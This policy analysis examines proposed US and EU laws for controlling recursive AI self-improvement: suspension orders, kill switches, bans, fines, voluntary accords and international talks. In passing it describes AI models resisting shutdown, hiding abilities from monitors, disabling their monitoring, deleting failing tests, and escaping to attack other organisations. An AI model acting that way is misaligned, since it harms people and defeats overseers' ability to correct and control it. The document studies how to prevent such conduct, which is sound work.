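Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one exists, except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, no court would consider whether the suspension was justified. The public might not hear of it, because the law requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress would still get a copy within three days.

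The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the deaths could be two years away. A court might object that this reading deprives "imminent" of its ordinary meaning. Which reading a court adopts matters a great deal for RSI, because a flaw that a research agent introduces may do no damage until a later model is in use.

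An order would also cover any model the developer made by modifying the suspended one, and any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or weights. Without this rule, a company could evade the order by transferring the model's abilities to a successor. But if the suspended model had only written the successor's training code, the successor would probably not count as trained on its outputs. The Secretary would have to name the successor in the order to cover it.

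The bill makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary who didn't want to act could therefore leave the power unused, which could easily happen under the present administration. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* quotes President Trump's prediction that AI companies are "really going to be policing each other".

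### The kill switch and the European recall

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take such steps after any of these incidents, if it happened outside structured testing:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
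- it hides an ability, intention or action from its monitors;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

This trigger applies only after an incident has happened, but it is very broad. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that the Secretary may order only action proportionate to the incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

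The bill would do little about a company that mainly automates its own research. It covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not cover Birch. The abilities it requires a company to maintain concern running a model and don't include stopping a training run. A shutdown switch in the company's data centre also can't stop a copy of the model on someone else's computers.

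Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able under Article 93 of the EU AI Act to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Commission doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. Removing a model from the market keeps it from customers but may not stop the company's own research agents from using it. The Commission can also request safeguards if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. That power may be more useful here, if the Act covers the model.

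### Banning superintelligence or self-improvement

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI that meets either of two definitions. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

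The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process for models. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced and permanent dissolution.

Crowell & Moring describe the bill's definition differently. They list criteria that include the ability to accelerate AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down, but they don't specify whether a system must meet one criterion or all of them. If accelerating AI research were enough, the ban would cover models that companies already use every day. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account,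 existing AI has the forbidden traits. The ambiguity is a serious problem in a law with 20-year sentences, because American courts can strike down criminal statutes that don't make clear what they forbid.

Khanna's bill would target RSI directly. He wants to ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams. Developers who disabled safeguards or logging could face criminal penalties. In an interview reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he described the target as "AI that can train itself" and acknowledged that nobody can build it yet.

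A ban would need careful wording, because AI can already train AI on a small scale. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a publicly available system to train the largest language model it could. After a single prompt, the system trained a small model from scratch, then improved it when he asked. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it. A statute would therefore have to be limited to successors of at least similar ability to the system that builds them, or it would ban this harmless demonstration.

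A temporary ban also needs a condition for ending it. At an October 2026 event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, the computer scientist Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead. The participants' proposals filled a spreadsheet and ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they disagreed because they had different outcomes in mind. If Khanna's ban lasts until the safeguards are adequate, the same disagreement could keep it in place indefinitely. The Sanders and Casar pause has a more definite end, but the new agency would decide how soon it came.

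Sanders has also proposed slowing AI development indirectly. His U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. This would limit the supply of chips, but companies could keep automating research in their existing data centres.

### Why a case-by-case order may come too late

Supporters of broad limits can point out that before an official issues an order, someone has to notice the danger, gather evidence and persuade the official to act. Nobody noticed the intrusion into Australia's Medicare system for at least 44 days. A flaw in a successor model's training data could stay hidden for longer, and that model might help to train another before anyone found the flaw. If people then permanently lost control of their AI systems, an order that arrived a month late would be useless.

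A government can lift an unnecessary pause, but it can't undo a catastrophe that kills most people or permanently removes them from power. Accepting a long delay can therefore make sense even if disaster is unlikely.

A general ban also treats competitors alike. If the Secretary stopped only Alder, the fictional market leader, its customers might move to a company with weaker safeguards, and the Secretary would know this when deciding whether to act. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause, and a rule that stopped every developer at once would remove that reason.

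### Banning only the handover of control

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this argument justifies a much narrower ban. In Hyperdimensional, he calls it a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws worldwide to prevent it. But he considers it ordinary technological progress to use AI as one input to better AI.

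Ball argues that each danger from faster progress comes with a benefit. Better AI for chemistry could help someone make a weapon, but it could also produce new materials. The holes a model finds in software already existed, and hostile states may know about them. He also expects a revolution in medicine, which weakens the claim that an unnecessary pause only causes delay, because the deaths of people waiting for a treatment are irreversible too. A ban could also hold back the safety work that relies on capable AI.

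These are good reasons not to ban all AI-assisted research, but they don't show that such research is safe. Ball accepts that it could greatly increase the risks within about a year. He would require the largest companies to have embedded evaluators, disclose worrying incidents, protect their systems and undergo audits. Those measures might reveal a danger in time, but someone would still need the power to act on it.

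A statute could draw at least part of Ball's line. "Control" is too vague for a criminal law, but a legislator could break it down into decisions that leave records. For example, a frontier developer might have to ensure that named people:

- choose the goals of each large training run and the behaviour it rewards;
- set a limit on its computation;
- approve any change to the monitoring or permissions of research agents;
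- can stop the run by means that the agents can't disable.

Agents could still write code, run experiments and propose the next ones, so most current research would remain legal. A company would break the law if its agents launched a large training run on their own, and the violation should be visible in its computer logs.

The harder case is when people make all these decisions but always follow the AI's advice. Conitzer compares these people to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to fairly simple software in a familiar setting, researchers will find it harder to resist a system that knows more than they do.

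No statutory wording can settle whether a person really made up their own mind. Inspectors could check how often people refused proposals and use comprehension audits to see whether they had understood them. A court could then ask whether the company took reasonable steps to keep people capable of refusing. The law would then have a clear rule for a complete handover and a looser standard for anything less, and only breaches of the clear rule should carry prison sentences.

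### Two powers under the proportionality test

Suppose Alder's research agents disable their monitoring, and the Secretary of Commerce orders Alder to stop using the model for research for 45 days but lets customers keep their access. The proportionality test gives quite different results for this order and the ban in the Sanders and Casar summary.

1. **Legitimate aim.** Both measures pass, because both try to prevent mass casualties and keep people in control.
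2. **Whether it works.** The order should work if the Commerce Department hears about the agents in time. The ban would probably reduce the risk for some years, since many of the leading developers are American. It wouldn't bind developers abroad, although the bill would have the government pursue international agreements and use export controls.
3. **No stricter than needed.** The order stops one use of one model, and the Secretary must lift it once the imminent risk has gone. The ban does well where it covers AI capable of disempowering humanity, since it is hard to think of a milder rule that would be enough. But it also covers any AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, however safe. The government would have to show that emergency orders, embedded evaluators and a ban on handing over control couldn't do the job.
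4. **Cost and protection.** Alder spends about $10 billion a year on AI development, so halting all of it for 45 days would idle about $1.2 billion of spending. That is more than the smallest amount of property damage that counts as a catastrophe. Stopping only the research use would cost far less. The ban would sacrifice many years of possible benefits, and a judge's view of the cost would depend almost entirely on the judge's estimate of the probability of disaster.

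The limited order passes the test, but an order halting all of Alder's work might not. The ban probably fails at step 3 because its first definition is so broad. It would have a better chance if it kept only the second definition and the pause ended on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it. American courts usually apply a less demanding test to economic regulation, so the ban might survive there anyway.

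### When a rival faces the same choice

Whether stopping reduces the danger depends partly on what rivals do. Conitzer models this as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start RSI. Starting gives that player a benefit of 1 and the other player nothing, but it causes expected damage $r$ to both.

He considers two extreme cases. In the first, the risks add up, so two RSI processes do twice the expected damage of one. In the second, RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, so a second process adds no expected damage. The table shows one company's payoff in each situation, and its rival faces the same choice.

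| Who starts RSI | Risks add up | $r = 0.25$ | $r = 0.75$ | $r = 1.5$ | Shared risk | $r = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1 - 2r$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | $1 - r$ | −0.5 |
| Only the company | $1 - r$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | $1 - r$ | −0.5 |
| Only its rival | $-r$ | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | $-r$ | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | | Start | Start | Hold back | | Do the same as the rival |

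When risks add up, starting changes a company's payoff by $1 - r$ whatever its rival does. If $r$ is 0.25, both companies start and both are better off. If $r$ is 0.75, both still start, but each would have been better off if neither had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which arises whenever $r$ is between 0.5 and 1. If $r$ is 1.5, even a selfish company has no reason to start.

With a shared risk of 1.5, the company should hold back if its rival does. But if the rival starts, the company faces the danger anyway and may as well collect the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one neighbour's candles will burn down the house anyway, the other loses nothing by lighting some too. He suggests that habit could lead people to this outcome. AI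 companies are used to everyone pushing ahead, so each expects the others to do the same with RSI.

The two games call for different laws. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each company gains 0.25 by breaking a promise to hold back, so the law needs a penalty larger than that. In the shared-risk game, a company wants to hold back as long as it trusts its rival enough. If $q$ is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

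$$-r(1-q) > 1-r, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{1}{r}.$$

At $r = 1.5$, the company must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will cooperate, so inspections that gave it this confidence could be enough without any penalty. At $r = 3$, it needs to be only a third sure. Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, provided both sides recognise the danger.

Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere between his two cases. If a second process adds a fraction $k$ of the first one's risk, following a rival is still worthwhile when $kr < 1$. At $r = 1.5$, this holds for any $k$ below two-thirds, so following can be tempting even when it adds a good deal of risk.

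The model gives both players the same $r$, but a real company may believe that its own RSI would be safer than its rival's, and so go first. The players also make a single decision, while real companies automate their research gradually. Conitzer notes that people could create a sharp decision by defining a red line, which is one argument for a statute that requires approval at a particular point. The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows $r$. Someone who believes it is 0.25 will logically conclude that a ban is foolish, while someone who believes it is 1.5 will just as logically conclude that starting RSI is foolish.

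### Amodei's call to slow down

In June, Anthropic was urging the AI industry to build a "brake pedal" (Isidore, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He warned that self-improvement threatened to outpace human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). He thought that within a year an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could lead to AI "taking over the entire internet".

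ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists three steps in his proposal: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

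In Conitzer's game, evaluators would help each company trust that its rivals were holding back. But an agreement to limit the pace of development could break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would have a better purpose, but their lawyers would probably want Congress to exempt the agreement from competition law first.

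The Trump administration rejected the idea. WLRN reports that Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty rules would smother innovation and lose the race to China. Common Dreams reports that Johnson wants any safeguards to be voluntary because he considers Congress less qualified than the people building the technology. Broad bans would also go against principles that all G20 members endorsed in early September. Forkast describes these principles as advising against new regulators specifically for AI.

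Congress's lack of expertise is a reason to give these decisions to specialists, but those specialists needn't work for the companies. The argument about China is stronger. An American slowdown would give up an advantage for very little if the risk from recursive self-improvement is small. If the risk is large and shared, neither winning the race nor slowing down alone would remove it. Khanna therefore wants an enforceable treaty with China that includes monitoring of the leading laboratories. According to IANS, he thinks Beijing would have its own reasons to sign, because a closed society has even more to fear from AI it can't control.

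Khanna also said that Amodei had not gone "nearly far enough" and that Anthropic's most obvious step would be to ban self-improvement. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who would rather open up self-improvement than slow it, had accused Anthropic in June of increasing the imbalance of power by using its best model for its own frontier research while restricting others. In the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Howard argues that a leading company that wanted a slowdown would stop using its top model for such research and let everyone else use it. He claims that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition".

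That isn't quite right, because the second-best company could use the leader's model to overtake it, and the frontier would move. But his concern about power is serious. If a slowdown limited only public releases, the leading companies could keep improving their models in private while everyone else waited. To be fair to their competitors, the slowdown would also have to cover internal use, and outsiders would have to be able to check it.

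## Regulators, penalties and voluntary agreements

A company is more likely to hold back if it expects someone to catch and punish rivals that don't. Authorities in the United States and the European Union share that job, but they differ widely in what they can demand and what penalties they can impose.

| Law | Who enforces it | What officials may demand | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | $1 million per violation |
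| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Attorney general, with an office of the financial regulator | The same, plus the safety framework | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Attorney general | As in California, plus a yearly audit report from 2028 | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, answers to questions and access to models | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
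| FRONTIER Act (if passed) | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | Registration, incident reports, risk summaries and audit reports | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| White House Accord | Nobody | Nothing | None |

State officials mostly receive the documents that the law requires developers to send. An attorney general can also subpoena records, but usually needs some reason to investigate. The AI Office can start by requesting information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request under Article 91 must state its purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. This flexibility is useful for overseeing automated research, because a legislature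 can't foresee everything a regulator will need to know about it.

### What a fine costs a large developer

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the European limit. For a provider with a worldwide turnover of $T$ million euros, the largest fine in millions of euros is

$$F = \max(0.03\,T,\; 15).$$

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and above that the percentage applies. A firm with a turnover of €40 billion therefore faces a fine of up to €1.2 billion. The table compares this with the American penalties, treating a euro as equal to a dollar.

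| Largest penalty for one violation | Amount | Time the firm takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, for a violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | Under 7 hours |
| EU AI Act | €1.2 billion | 11 days |

Suppose skipping a safety review lets this firm release a model 30 days early and make an extra €80 million in profit. If the firm cares only about money, neither American penalty would deter it, even if the attorney general were certain to win. The European fine would deter it if the firm thought it had more than about a 7% chance of paying the maximum. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for breaking an emergency order would also deter the firm, because disobeying would cost it $10 million a day and bring in less than €3 million a day.

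The American caps could allow larger total penalties if one failure counted as many violations. If a court treated each of 1,000 unreviewed changes to training code as a separate violation, California's maximum penalty would rise to $1 billion.

The Commission can also fine companies less than the European maximum, or not at all. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* reports that since April 2023 the Commission has made 20 preliminary findings of a breach under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, but has fined only three companies. The largest fine was €550 million, for the online retailer AliExpress. The Commission replies to critics that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. That is a fair answer for social media, but some of these cases have lasted years, and a frontier AI developer could replace its models several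 times in that period. An early order to change the developer's conduct would therefore probably achieve more than a large fine later.

Turnover is also a poor basis for fining a company that mostly automates its own research. Birch, the invented research company, earned $40 million last year but spends about $1.3 billion a year. The largest fine it could face in Europe would be €15 million, or about 1% of its spending. A limit of 3% of turnover or AI spending, whichever was higher, would raise the maximum to about $39 million.

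### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in the week of 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* reports that the office sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said these included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The office asked how the companies protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It asked other companies about copyright and training data.

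The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on other organisations then became the first hard case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models that are still being tested. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

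That interpretation makes sense as policy, since an escaped model can do as much harm as a released one. But the Act's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the market, and a provider whose model escapes has not obviously done that. The interpretation would also leave a research agent uncovered until it escaped, so it would do little about flaws the agent put into its successor.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.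 The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that the office also asked what the companies had changed in response, and that independent experts had contributed questions.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the Commission's action an investigation. However, Virkkunen told journalists in November that information requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations, which suggests that no formal investigation had begun. The Commission sent its questions in November, 108 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October, so the answers may partly describe systems it has already superseded.

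American enforcement has relied on older law, such as the public nuisance and unfair competition rules behind California's November suit against OpenAI.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign. The one-page text asks each company to take four steps:

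1. Set up internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment and prevent unintended hacking.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the controls too.
4. Give an independent board committee responsibility for overseeing the work and receiving the reports.

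The first step is broader than many of the duties in state law because it covers training as well as release. The third step is weaker than it looks because the auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company with weak controls could therefore pass, just as a company with a weak framework can pass the Illinois audit. Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method.

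The accord is a joint statement by Trump and six executives, and it doesn't create a legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Congress didn't pass it, and it gives no court or agency power to punish a breach. It isn't obviously a contract either, because the government promised the companies nothing specific in return. The Illinois act is a useful comparison because it also requires an outside audit.

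| Element of a duty | White House Accord | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| A person who is bound | Nobody legally, though six companies made the promise | Every large frontier developer |
| A required act | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Following a published framework and hiring an outside auditor |
| A deadline or trigger | None reported | Every year from 2028 |
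| Evidence | Reports to the board committee | An audit report to the state, with a redacted version for the public |
| A sanction | None | A fine |

The accord fully includes only the second element, and even there it leaves much for the companies to decide. It could still be a step towards a statute, because the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a company that has already hired an auditor has less reason to resist a law requiring one.

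### When a company breaks a public promise

A company can face legal action over a promise that is not itself enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in a case about its privacy practices. The FTC could demand a penalty because Facebook had broken a 2012 order. For a first deception, the FTC can usually obtain an order but not a fine, so a company may pay little for its first broken promise.

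State consumer law can be quicker. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but courts have counted each affected customer as a separate violation, so 400 customers would bring the total to SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Investors can also sue a publicly traded company that misleads them about something important.

These laws work better against false statements of fact than against broken promises. Suppose Alder, the invented market leader, had signed the accord. If it announced that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, a prosecutor could prove the statement false, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk management might apply too. If Alder had only promised to work with an auditor and never hired one, the prosecutor would probably have to show that it didn't intend to keep the promise when it made it. Claims that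 rely on words like "robust" are even harder to prosecute, because courts often treat such words as ordinary corporate boasting.

The accord might be most useful in a negligence case. The clinics in the earlier example could cite it as evidence that leading companies consider outside checks a normal precaution. A judge needn't agree, but Alder would have to explain why it had not taken a precaution it had publicly called critical to safety.

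### Federal or state rules

In the United States, a valid federal statute can override, or preempt, state law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Those states could argue from the word "new" that the duties they already impose would survive, though that reading doesn't fit the sponsors' stated purpose well.

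Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her summary of 19 November proposes "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force. The table shows the probable effect of each version, assuming the federal deadline for reporting incidents stays at 72 hours.

| State rule | Bill as introduced | Reported revision |
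|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Overridden | Overridden, because it is weaker |
| A future New York duty to report near misses | Barred | Allowed if stricter than the federal duty |
| A future state duty to publish risk reports on models below 10²⁶ FLOP | Barred | Allowed |
| General consumer protection law | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Politico reported that the revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These duties could fill the largest gap in American reporting law, but Trahan hasn't published the full text. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds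 needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a company operating in fifty states shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of instructions. In December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that inconsistent rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions.

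The argument is stronger for AI law in general than for laws on frontier developers. Only three states have such laws. The states copied much of the wording from one another, and the laws don't cover most small businesses. Where reporting duties overlap, a state could accept a copy of the federal report. California's SB 53 already allows this for incident reports if the federal rules are about as strict as the state's, or stricter.

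Opponents fear that a federal minimum would become a maximum. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, would turn the current state floor "into a federal ceiling". The draft would have suspended for three years state laws on how developers build models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how his bill on frontier developers failed in the state senate after the White House opposed it, so federal pressure can stop a state law without preemption.

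For self-improving AI, a floor seems clearly better than a ceiling. The Under Secretary could only raise the FRONTIER Act's computation threshold, so under the bill as introduced, only Congress could impose these duties on a dangerous model trained with less computation. Under a floor, one state could cover such models and others could learn from the results.

A federal floor needs a way to decide which law is more protective. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours but count loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while another state might allow ten days and count every loss of control. A judge comparing the laws as a whole would have to weigh faster reporting against broader coverage. Congress could avoid this by requiring that laws be compared one rule at a time, so that the shortest deadline and the widest definition would both apply.

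### International standards and talks

National rules also leave countries measuring the same risk in different ways. In September OpenAI proposed international technical standards for advanced AI, with an emphasis on alignment research and RSI. According to Infocom, the standards would include:

- common measures of progress towards RSI;
- rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review;
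- shared methods for classifying, tracking and reporting incidents.

OpenAI would build on the network of national AI safety institutes, including those in Britain, France, Japan, India and Kenya. Governments would decide whether and how to give the standards legal force. The company rules out using them for licensing, compulsory testing before release or model approval. It also opposes fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until there are safe conditions for it.

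Common measures would be an improvement, because a regulator can't compare the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish on automated research. These measures could also gain some legal force quickly, since a large developer that adopted a precise standard in its SB 53 framework could be fined for ignoring it.

But a standard doesn't have to lead to any action. Without licensing or a separate power to stop it, a developer could still use a model for research after it failed every agreed test. OpenAI has an obvious interest in avoiding licences, though the argument that an approval process could delay safer models along with dangerous ones is a respectable one. The proposal would be stronger if it included the powers a government should have after a bad result.

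OpenAI identifies collective action as a problem, and it is hardest to solve between rivals such as the United States and China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI, with plans for a channel to discuss incidents and a further exchange by November. Such a channel could help one country warn the other about an escaped agent, which would be useful even if they agreed on nothing else, but it wouldn't let either country check whether the other's laboratories were holding back on recursive self-improvement.

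That would require ways to inspect research without exposing military or commercial secrets. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill to let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on safety measures, tests and verification methods. In Conitzer's shared-risk game, holding back makes sense for a player only if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same. A diplomatic promise alone is unlikely to provide that confidence, but inspections that both sides accepted might.
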